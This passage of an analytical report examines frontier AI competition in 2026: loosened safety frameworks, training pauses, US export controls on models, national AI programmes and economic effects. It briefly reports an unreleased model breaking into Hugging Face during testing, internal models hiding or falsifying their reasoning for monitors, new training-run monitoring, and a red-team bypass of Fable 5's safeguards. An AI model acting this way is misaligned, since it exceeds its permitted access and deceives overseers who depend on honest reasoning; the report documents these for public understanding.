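- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

These conditions prevent a company from quietly relaxing its safeguards, but the third is weaker than it looks. Once a rival has released a dangerous model, another adds little to the risk, and every later developer can make the same argument. The least careful company could then set the standard for the rest, which would only have to be slightly more careful. An open-weight model is the most likely trigger because anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards.

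AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2025 version clearer than the old one but "not much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has also come to allow weaker safeguards in response to competitors. The first version, in September 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state heading recklessly towards catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. The October 2024 version extended this to ordinary competitors. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to the overall risk. In that case, the company promised to acknowledge the danger and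 press the US government to regulate.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledge to stop training models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. Google DeepMind had similarly written in February 2025 that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted them too.

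This is the most direct evidence that competition affects safety policy, because the companies cite competition as a reason. The evidence concerns what they permit themselves to do, and their conduct in 2026 was more cautious than the wording might suggest.

### Pauses and restricted releases

During testing in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed new precautions to that incident and to early signs that its upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold.

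OpenAI also made a new monitoring system compulsory for its most capable training runs. The system checks every token and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. It adds about 20% to the compute a run needs. If a developer's compute doubles every six months, the extra compute equals about seven weeks of growth, which is a significant but manageable burden. The model that broke into Hugging Face had no such monitoring because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do.

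On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and said it needed stronger safeguards. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI did this while Fable 5 held first place on Epoch AI's index, so a company that has lost the lead can still slow down. But OpenAI took these steps only because of a break-in, and its commitment to safety staff is in dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

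Other developers have also held models back, including Anthropic with Mythos Preview and Google with Gemini 4 Argon. Restricted release lets defenders find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get the same tool. The developer also benefits, because it can still announce its lead and sign up valuable customers.

Outside evaluators now have more access to unreleased work too. METR's investigation at Anthropic took months and drew on confidential evidence. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, which Anthropic said were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In this case competition limited what the public could learn from the inspection but didn't stop it. OpenAI faced the same trade-off over its loss data, and Pachocki published the data while admitting that they showed competitors where the company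 stood.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many staff no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some of those models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first, and some wanted to stop training new models altogether.

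The sources are anonymous, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter, but these sources have seen models that outsiders haven't. The companies don't dismiss the concern either. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

### Why keeping a model in-house doesn't end the contest

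Staff at both companies have debated reserving future frontier models for internal use. That would stop outsiders from misusing them, but the companies could still use each model to build the next one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic's staff informally estimate the speed-up from internal models at about 12 times.

Cotra checks whether such a large number is plausible, starting from METR's finding that the pace of progress has doubled. Progress comes from more training compute and better methods. If both used to contribute equally and compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If methods used to contribute two-thirds of the progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

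Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

With the same compute for experiments, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about METR's estimate, Cotra estimates four to nine times at the start of the acceleration and about ten times now, because researchers find the easiest ideas first.

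The staff's figure is self-reported, and Cotra's depends on the assumption that AI caused the doubling, which nostalgebraist doubts. Even a much smaller speed-up would give a rival good reason to keep racing. Withholding a model also stops followers from distilling it, so the developer's lead could grow without a public release, and competitors would have to guess how far behind they were.

As Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The model that broke into Hugging Face, for example, was unreleased at the time.

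Companies would also keep competing commercially. Anthropic can't meet its compute commitments with a model that earns nothing. Mills describes a possible compromise in which companies keep their most capable models to themselves and use them in products they sell for business, science and mathematics. They would still compete for the same customers, but outside researchers would have less chance to test the models behind the products.

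## Who can cut off access to a frontier model, and what can other nations do?

A customer can lose access to a model even if the developer wants to keep selling it. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models three days after their release, cutting off all users, including those in allied countries. China's government can also keep a model off the market. Most other countries depend on American or Chinese models, and many are spending heavily to reduce that dependence.

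### From a voluntary order to a forced withdrawal

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to those models up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

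The 30-day period ends when the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. A May draft had allowed 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order also states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing of AI models.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent it a letter. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic needed a licence to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. The requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick gave no reasons. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it shut off both models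 for everyone.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. Lutnick attributed the decision to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reports that Anthropic had first agreed to look for and address security risks proactively.

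OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it instead released the model on 26 June to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. OpenAI objected that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default", but said accepting it this time was the "strongest path to broader availability", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The general release followed on 9 July.

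### How dangerous was Fable 5?

The dispute began when Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's version as described by David Sacks, who said the method made it possible to operate a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes something much less serious. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

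This is good evidence that the reported examples gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the method, which might also have worked on requests that only Fable 5 could carry out. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to Fable 5.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call from Amazon. He named CAISI when asked who had done the evaluation. He also said the State, Defense and Energy departments didn't have to approve such a letter.

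That answer doesn't fit easily with Anthropic's account that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have thought differently on 12 June. But if Anthropic is right, the government's own testers came to think highly of the safeguards over which the company had just lost its release.

Anthropic also trained a new filter, which blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, so the settlement still inconveniences users slightly.

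### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export licence for a particular item. The Commerce Department can send one without public consultation. It has regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security explains. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to extend export controls to models and access to them.

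Export law fits a model's weights best, because anyone who obtains them has the technology itself. But Fable 5's customers never receive the weights. Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answer might count as an export if it contained information needed to develop, say, a controlled hacking tool. Lutnick's letter covered whole models, though, and didn't mention particular answers.

The government therefore probably has to argue that using a model over the internet is itself an export. The rules have traditionally treated such use as a service, and they don't cover services. The House bill on remote access, which passed in January, suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover such use.

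Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also objects that one provision the letter cited concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, yet the letter applied to foreign nationals from all countries. The government could reply that access amounts to export because users can distil a model from its answers. But the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude compiled software, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the original program from it.

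The company Legion Legaltech sued over the letter on 23 June, and the Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week later. By then the letter had achieved its purpose, and Anthropic had obeyed it long before a court could rule on its legality.

### Licensing without a licensing law

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. He makes the argument in detail in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. The government sets the standard a model has to meet, influences who gets early access and has a say in when the public can use it. Companies may refuse to take part, but they saw what happened to Anthropic, and OpenAI accepted limits on its own release two weeks later.

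Kessler came close to confirming this when he told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the executive order. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already concluded in June that the voluntary programme was really compulsory.

A White House official told CNBC in July that the White House doesn't approve companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). But two people familiar with the matter said in the same report that the administration was deciding which companies could have early access, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI used to make.

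The effect on the leading developers can fairly be called licensing, but an ordinary licensing law would protect them better, because it would normally tell a company what standard to meet, set a deadline for the decision and allow an appeal. Just Security points out that the administration couldn't lawfully have used the order to create a compulsory system without authority from Congress. Requests and the threat of another letter give the administration most of the power of such a system without having to ask Congress.

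Conner worries that a president could use this power to favour political allies or companies his family has invested in. He offers no evidence that this has happened with model releases. But while the criteria stay secret, outsiders would struggle to tell a biased decision from one based on real danger.

Officials finished the framework around the start of August and described it to AI companies on 4 August, but the White House did not plan to publish it, according to Techdirt. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. These probably include models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not SpaceX or Meta.

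The framework exempts American open-weight models, although nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. The exemption does little harm while the best American open models trail the closed ones, but it would become a serious gap if they caught up. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps: developers may decline to take part, or 30 days may be too short to find the risks.

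In October, Conner still found it unclear which models the framework covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments. The answer matters to Britain because UK AISI tests American models. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

### China's controls

China has openly required approval since August 2023. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, a service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before it opens to the public. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers must write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a list of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a list it should answer. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered.

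The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, argues that China's registration system has turned into licensing and gives the government a veto over what AI products may say. It warns that White House vetting could also turn into licensing. Both systems already give officials leverage over a launch, but China's standard is public and mostly concerns content, while the American test is secret and concerns hacking.

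Chinese rules also keep foreign models out. A company that builds a public service on someone else's model is supposed to use a registered one, which in practice excludes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. American developers restrict access too. OpenAI blocked access to its programming interface from China in July 2024, and since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve companies majority-owned by Chinese companies.

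The registration rules don't apply to a model that a developer offers only to foreigners. China has a separate list of technologies that need an export licence. In 2020 it added personalised recommendation systems to the list, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. In January 2026 the commerce ministry announced a review of Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders, to see whether the deal complied with export controls and other rules.

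Moonshot still published Kimi K3's weights in July. But Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China could restrict later models, for instance after someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Beijing could stop people abroad from getting the next version, but it couldn't take back weights they already had.

### How much does dependence matter?

Woodward and Rogoyski see all this as a security problem for every country outside the United States and China. Defenders increasingly need strong models to find and fix weaknesses in software. A foreign government can cut off access to those models within days, and hardly any country can build a replacement. The United States and China control about 90% of the compute for frontier AI. In an April 2026 index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, all fifty top-ranked models came from those two countries.

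One comparison is with satellite navigation. Europe built its own system, Galileo, because the United States could deny it access to GPS in a crisis, a worry that decades of alliance had not removed.

The events of June are weaker evidence than this comparison suggests. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few businesses can have relied on it. Customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and many other models. CEPA, a think tank on relations between Europe and the United States, says the withdrawal hurt cyber defenders, but it mainly showed that the US government could cut off access to a model. Cutting off a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would do far more damage.

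Other nations have some protection because American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, but this didn't prevent the June letter. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that controls can take time to fail, and a country that waits months for an equivalent model is exposed in the meantime.

### What each option protects against

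| Option | Protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Buy from several American developers | One company failing or withdrawing a model | Washington restricts all of them |
| Run Chinese open-weight models on local servers | Anyone switching off the service | China withholds the next version, or the model has hidden faults |
| Adapt an open model | Neglect of local languages and needs | The original model becomes outdated |
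| Train a national model | Losing access to new foreign models | The model falls behind, and its chips are imported |
| Own the compute | A foreign cloud company cutting off service | The United States restricts new chips |
| Pool with allies | Costs that one country can't afford | Partners disagree about who gets priority |

A second supplier helps only if the same decision can't remove both. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 10% chance of being unavailable at some point in a year. The chance that this happens to both is 1% if the risks are independent, but 10% if one government decides for both. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, plus an open-weight model as a fallback.

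The fallback is cheap to run on a small scale. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion to $5 billion and need 130 to 180 megawatts of power. At the same rates, the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for K3 would cost $2 million to $3 million and draw about 100 kilowatts. Serving a whole government would take more than one such installation, and they estimate it would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

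Users should also keep their own copy of the weights. A foreign ministry that runs K3 through an American cloud company could lose access if the United States restricted the model, but a copy on its own servers would keep working. In July, after reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models, two groups of technology companies publicly defended open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite.

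Training a national model is a different proposition. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a leading training run has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, or 3.5 a year since 2020. Better methods also halve the compute needed for a given level of ability about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Last year's model is therefore cheaper to build for two reasons: its developer spent less on it, and the same result now takes less compute. If a country spends a fraction f of the cost of a leading run, costs grow by a factor g a year and efficiency by a factor a, its lag in years is roughly

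ln(1/f) / ln(g × a).

A country that spends a tenth as much as the leaders would be 12 to 14 months behind. If its budget stayed the same while theirs kept growing, it would fall about six months further behind every year. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that the country's engineers learn every new method immediately.

The best Chinese models are six to nine months behind, and other countries don't have to pay to train them. A government that wants the most capable model it can control should therefore download one. Training its own makes sense mainly as insurance in case China stops publishing its models, and as a way to keep engineers who know how to train them.

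### What countries are building

Some of Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for national programmes come from blogs and consultancies, and many are targets or announcements. They still show how differently governments have approached the problem.

**France**, home to Mistral, has the strongest claim to a national developer. In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion, including €1.3 billion from the Dutch company ASML. Anthropic raised more than thirty times Mistral's total in a single round the following May. In late October 2026 Mistral released the weights of Large 4, as The Next Web reported. The model has a trillion parameters, although parameter count is a poor guide to quality. Europeans can run it without permission from Washington or Beijing, but Mistral still depends on American export policy because its own data centres use Nvidia chips.

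After the June withdrawal, the French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight. **The European Union** hopes to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Even five gigafactories together would have fewer chips than SpaceX's Colossus 2, which has about 550,000. Europe would import the chips and pay roughly twice the American price for industrial electricity.

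**Britain** has no frontier developer of its own, because Google DeepMind, which began there, belongs to Alphabet. It has committed £2 billion to increase public compute twentyfold by 2030, and capacity grew from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (billions of billions of operations per second) in a year. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about five megawatts, while a frontier cluster draws well over 100. A British consortium is using Isambard-AI to build an open-weight model, due in late 2026. These investments give Britain a fallback and people who can evaluate foreign models, but they couldn't restore access to Fable 5 in June.

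**The United Arab Emirates** has reportedly put $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It has produced the Falcon family of open-weight models. It has also agreed with the United States on a five-gigawatt campus, and in return accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. **Saudi Arabia** plans to invest more than $100 billion through a state-backed company, Humain, on similar terms. Both countries are buying a great deal of compute, which ties them more closely to the United States.

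**India** approved about $1.25 billion for its national AI programme in 2024. One result is a family of models from the start-up Sarvam, trained on Indian languages for uses such as health and education. **Japan** is paying for selected domestic models as a fallback while continuing to buy foreign ones. Japanese media reported in December 2025 that the government planned to spend about 1 trillion yen over five years on a home-grown model.

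**South Korea** made its programme a contest. In 2025 the government chose five teams to build models from scratch, with a budget of about 530 billion won ($390 million), and planned to narrow them to two. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company, after finding that its model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. Even a wealthy company with its own researchers had found it easier to borrow a component, which shows how hard it is to be fully independent.

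About 70% of the projects tracked worldwide by the index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite have a similar dependence, because they involve a foreign partner, usually an American one. A national data centre full of American chips protects a country from a cloud company's decisions, but much less from the US government's.

### Countries that can't build their own

Ethiopia has no realistic prospect of training a frontier model. Gorsky (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*, puts the country's total generating capacity at about 9,500 megawatts, less than the 10,000 that OpenAI's Stargate project plans to use. Africa has 18% of the world's people and under 1% of its data centre capacity. African AI start-ups raised about $14 million in the second quarter of 2025, which wouldn't pay for one training run of a leading model.

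Gorsky concludes that Africa cannot build the best models and, for now, can neither operate them nor obtain access to them. This is too pessimistic about the electricity needed to operate them, since a 64-chip installation for K3 would use about a hundred-thousandth of Ethiopia's generating capacity. The shortage of specialists is harder to solve. In 2023 Nigeria, with more than 200 million people, had 8,352 cybersecurity professionals, compared with 482,985 in the United States.

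Anthropic's early partners for Mythos included no African government, company or university. Gorsky advises African governments to negotiate with the developers and join international groups that share information about threats, because building their own capacity would take years. Many of these governments' networks depend on Huawei equipment, which could make American partners reluctant to cooperate. Kenya can offer geothermal power in return, and is using it to attract a data centre campus with foreign partners. Ethiopia could probably afford to run a downloaded model now, and would gain more from training people to use it than from building its own.

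## Does leading at the frontier bring the economic gains?

So far, the lead has brought American developers most of the revenue from AI models, but it has added little to the American economy as a whole. Economists disagree about whether this will last.

One view is that the leader gains most, because the company with the best model wins the most valuable work and can use that model to help build the next one, which extends its lead. Anthropic seems to be betting on this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as a plan to use AI to improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

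The other view is that most of the gains go to whoever spreads good-enough AI through the economy, and that followers get the technology cheaply. Its supporters often point to electricity. As Rinehart (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee, early factories were arranged around one large engine that drove every machine by belts. Electric motors made a better layout possible, but only for owners willing to redesign the factory.

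| | If the leader gains most | If wide adoption matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' revenue | Goes mainly to the best models | Shifts towards cheap models |
| Prices | The best model keeps a large premium | Prices fall towards the cost of running a model |
| Growth | Fastest in the leading country, which pulls further ahead | Fastest where firms adopt AI and reorganise, whoever made the model |

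The two views differ mainly on how quickly newer models become more valuable to the firms that use them. Suppose a country's gain is the share of its economy that uses AI, a, multiplied by the benefit to each user, and that better models raise this benefit by a fraction g each year. A follower whose models are L months behind gains as much as the leader if

a_follower / a_leader = (1 + g)^(L/12).

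With a nine-month lag and g at 50%, a follower needs 1.36 times the leader's adoption rate to match it, or 41% against the leader's 30%. If AI-assisted research pushed g to 300%, the follower would need 85%. A lag of six to nine months is therefore a modest handicap when g is 50% but a severe one when g is 300%.

### Where the revenue goes

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was $81 billion as of October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic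 Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) reported that this was $10 billion more than a month before and that 11,900 customers were each paying over $100,000 a year.

Chinese developers earn far less, although the figures are incomplete. Alibaba's models and apps division had third-quarter revenue of about $650 million, a twenty-sixth of Anthropic's. In its listing documents, MiniMax reported revenue of about $53 million for the first nine months of 2025, compared with roughly $2.5 billion for Anthropic over the same period. ByteDance and DeepSeek don't publish comparable numbers, and ByteDance's could be large.

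The timing of sales also supports the first view. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter growth at 45%, well down on the previous quarter, and attributes the slowdown to a period when its models performed poorly in practice compared with rivals'. OpenAI grew by nearly 50% in the same quarter. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the rebound to demand for newer models and business products. Customers apparently follow quality within months, so a lead has to be renewed constantly to be worth much. The Straits Times adds that OpenAI cut prices aggressively, so quality wasn't the only attraction.

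High revenue hasn't brought steady profits. Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge related to financing agreements. Mowshowitz explains that the company had to revalue notes as its share price rose, and says its cash flow was positive in the first half. The company had returned to an operating loss by the third quarter, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

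Revenue also measures only what developers charge. If a Chinese factory saves a million dollars with a model that costs it a thousand, China gains far more than the developer earns.

### Do businesses pay for the best model?

Nobody seems to have measured what share of businesses choose the best model over the cheapest. The nearest evidence comes from Ramp, an American company that handles other businesses' spending. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), reports that fewer than 6% of the businesses in Ramp's data use the platforms associated with open models. In a March 2026 poll, open models were similarly rare among consumers who use AI.

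The 6% probably understates the use of cheap models. A business that runs Qwen on rented servers may be counted only as a customer of the cloud company, and some closed models, such as GPT-6.2 Sol, are also inexpensive. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, mostly because they are inexpensive, customisable and perform close to the frontier, but that much of this use is hard to track.

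Software developers who can switch models easily have moved toward Chinese ones. On OpenRouter, Chinese models went from almost no share of the leading models' tokens in late 2024 to about the same share as American models in April 2026. They cost a quarter to a fifth as much as American models for similar performance on many programming tasks, according to Huxiu's summary of research by the think tank RAND. A separate RAND analysis of web traffic found a much smaller rise in Chinese models' worldwide share, from about 3% to 13%. One reason may be that price hardly matters to ordinary users. Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) point out in *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* that most people use free versions and never see the difference in price.

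On this evidence, most American businesses still buy from the leading closed developers, but the heaviest and most technically skilled users are moving towards cheaper models. Carollo and colleagues think others may follow.

### How widely do firms use AI?

Surveys suggest that Chinese firms are at least as keen on AI as firms elsewhere. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) cites a KPMG survey in which 81% of Chinese firms had deployed AI agents in their technology departments, compared with 69% worldwide. It also cites a survey in which 47.8% of Chinese professionals used AI daily, up 16.3 percentage points in a year. Xinhua is a state news agency. A recruitment website helped organise the second survey, so its sample probably leans towards office workers.

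Firms can use AI without getting the gains they expected. In a Deloitte China survey of 205 executives, almost half said returns were below expectations, and many couldn't calculate the return at all, according to Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms’ Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations*. Chinese firms don't seem discouraged, though. Yicai Global's *Most Chinese Firms Are Willing to Hike AI Investment, Accenture Survey Says* reports that 57% of firms in a similar-sized survey planned to put new money into AI.

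Western firms are in much the same position. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms actively used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Carollo and colleagues likewise find that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all.

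None of these surveys asked the same questions of matched samples in both countries, so they can't show which one is ahead. RAND's *AI Development in the United States and China*, published on 17 August 2026, compares the two directly, but it covers only companies that develop AI, 743 American and 438 Chinese, and leaves out those that only use it. It is a dataset rather than a survey, despite the headline of Zhou (2026), *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*.

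RAND's researchers started with 26,629 candidates and kept the for-profit companies with direct evidence of developing AI themselves. They then had a language model search for details of each one. About a fifth of the companies in each country build general-purpose base models. The big differences are in what the companies make and for whom:

| Share of AI developers | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
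| Selling software only | 26% | 61% |
| Serving manufacturing | 30% | 15% |
| Serving transport | 26% | 15% |
| Serving energy | 12% | 6% |
| Serving health and life sciences | 17% | 28% |
| Serving scientific research | 5% | 10% |

Chinese developers are twice as likely as American ones to serve manufacturers, but the American sample is larger, so the company counts are closer, at about 131 Chinese and 111 American. The researchers checked the language model's work against human answers for only 25 companies, and Chinese companies disclosed less about themselves. China's emphasis on physical industry is still fairly clear from where developers hope to sell, but the data don't measure whether Chinese factories have become more productive.

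### Spreading AI at home and selling it abroad

Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI to boost a wide range of industries and services, and that AGI isn't their goal. *Two Loops* (2026), written for the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, argues that China's open models reinforce its dominance in manufacturing.

The main policy is AI Plus, which the State Council, China's cabinet, set out in an official opinion in August 2025. It covers six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its targets are:

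- **By 2027,** new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications should have a penetration rate above 70%.
- **By 2030,** the rate should exceed 90%, and the "intelligent economy" should be an important source of growth.
- **By 2035,** China should have fully entered an intelligent economy and society.

The opinion doesn't define penetration, so officials will have a lot of freedom to decide whether China has met the target. KPMG's 81% would already meet it, although that figure covers only technology departments. In January 2026, eight government bodies issued a plan for manufacturing that is easier to check. It calls for 1,000 industrial AI agents, 100 high-quality industrial datasets and 500 model applications by 2027. But these are counts of projects, and China could meet all of these targets without producing more per worker.

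The United States is trying to earn money from other countries' adoption of AI. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order inviting groups of companies to export complete packages of American AI technology, including chips, data centre equipment, cloud services, data systems, models, security and applications. The government can support these packages with loans, guarantees and other finance.

A package like this earns American companies money at every stage and makes the buyer more dependent on the United States, whereas a free download of Qwen earns Alibaba nothing directly. The withdrawal of Fable 5 and November's chip licensing rule can't help sales. Daniels and Dohmen (2026), in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, recommend adjusting export controls and giving American open models more support. The House committee complained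 in November that the United States had no open-weight model to match China's on price and performance, and Amazon released Ergo eleven days later.

### Why data centres have added so little to GDP

The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom that came with it. This is surprisingly little given that the investment now costs about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP.

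Imports account for most of the difference. GDP measures what a country produces, so the price of a foreign server is added as investment and subtracted as an import. If a company spends $100 on a data centre, $75 of it on imported equipment, GDP rises by $25.

Furman uses the 75% figure for the whole boom, with about 90% for computers, 80% for communications equipment and 10% for construction. By the third quarter of 2026, spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, and imported equipment accounted for about one percentage point of that. The remaining 0.3 points are close to his final estimate. He used the Federal Reserve's economic model, which also allows for workers spending their extra wages and for higher interest rates discouraging other investment.

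Rising share prices add about as much again because shareholders feel richer and spend more. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in American share values since ChatGPT's launch.

Some estimates are much higher. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reported in August that AI could be driving around a third of growth. Ignoring imports can easily produce a number like that. The extra 1.3% of GDP built up over about two and a quarter years, or nearly 0.6 points a year. If the economy grows by 2% a year, that looks like 29% of growth. Furman's 0.3%, spread over the same period, is only about 7%, or 13% with the stock market included.

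Trade data support the lower figures. In the third quarter, AI-related investment and AI-related imports had roughly equal and opposite effects on growth, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). But Furman warns in *What If?* that his model tends to show small responses and handles supply chains and the financial system poorly.

### Has AI made workers more productive?

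Furman's estimates leave out any productivity gains from using AI, though most of the long-run benefit would have to come from them. He sees signs of such gains but calls them "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues also find a small effect so far, and think the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly reflects things that happened before generative AI spread.

Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect from AI on productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. The executives surveyed predicted that over the next three years AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut jobs by 0.7%.

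Optimists think the gains are late rather than missing. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) that productivity growth doubled in 2025 as firms began to benefit from earlier investment. He helped develop the idea of a productivity J-curve, in which firms first spend time and money training staff and reorganising work. Statisticians count this as a cost but mostly not as output, so measured productivity dips, then rises when the new methods start to raise output.

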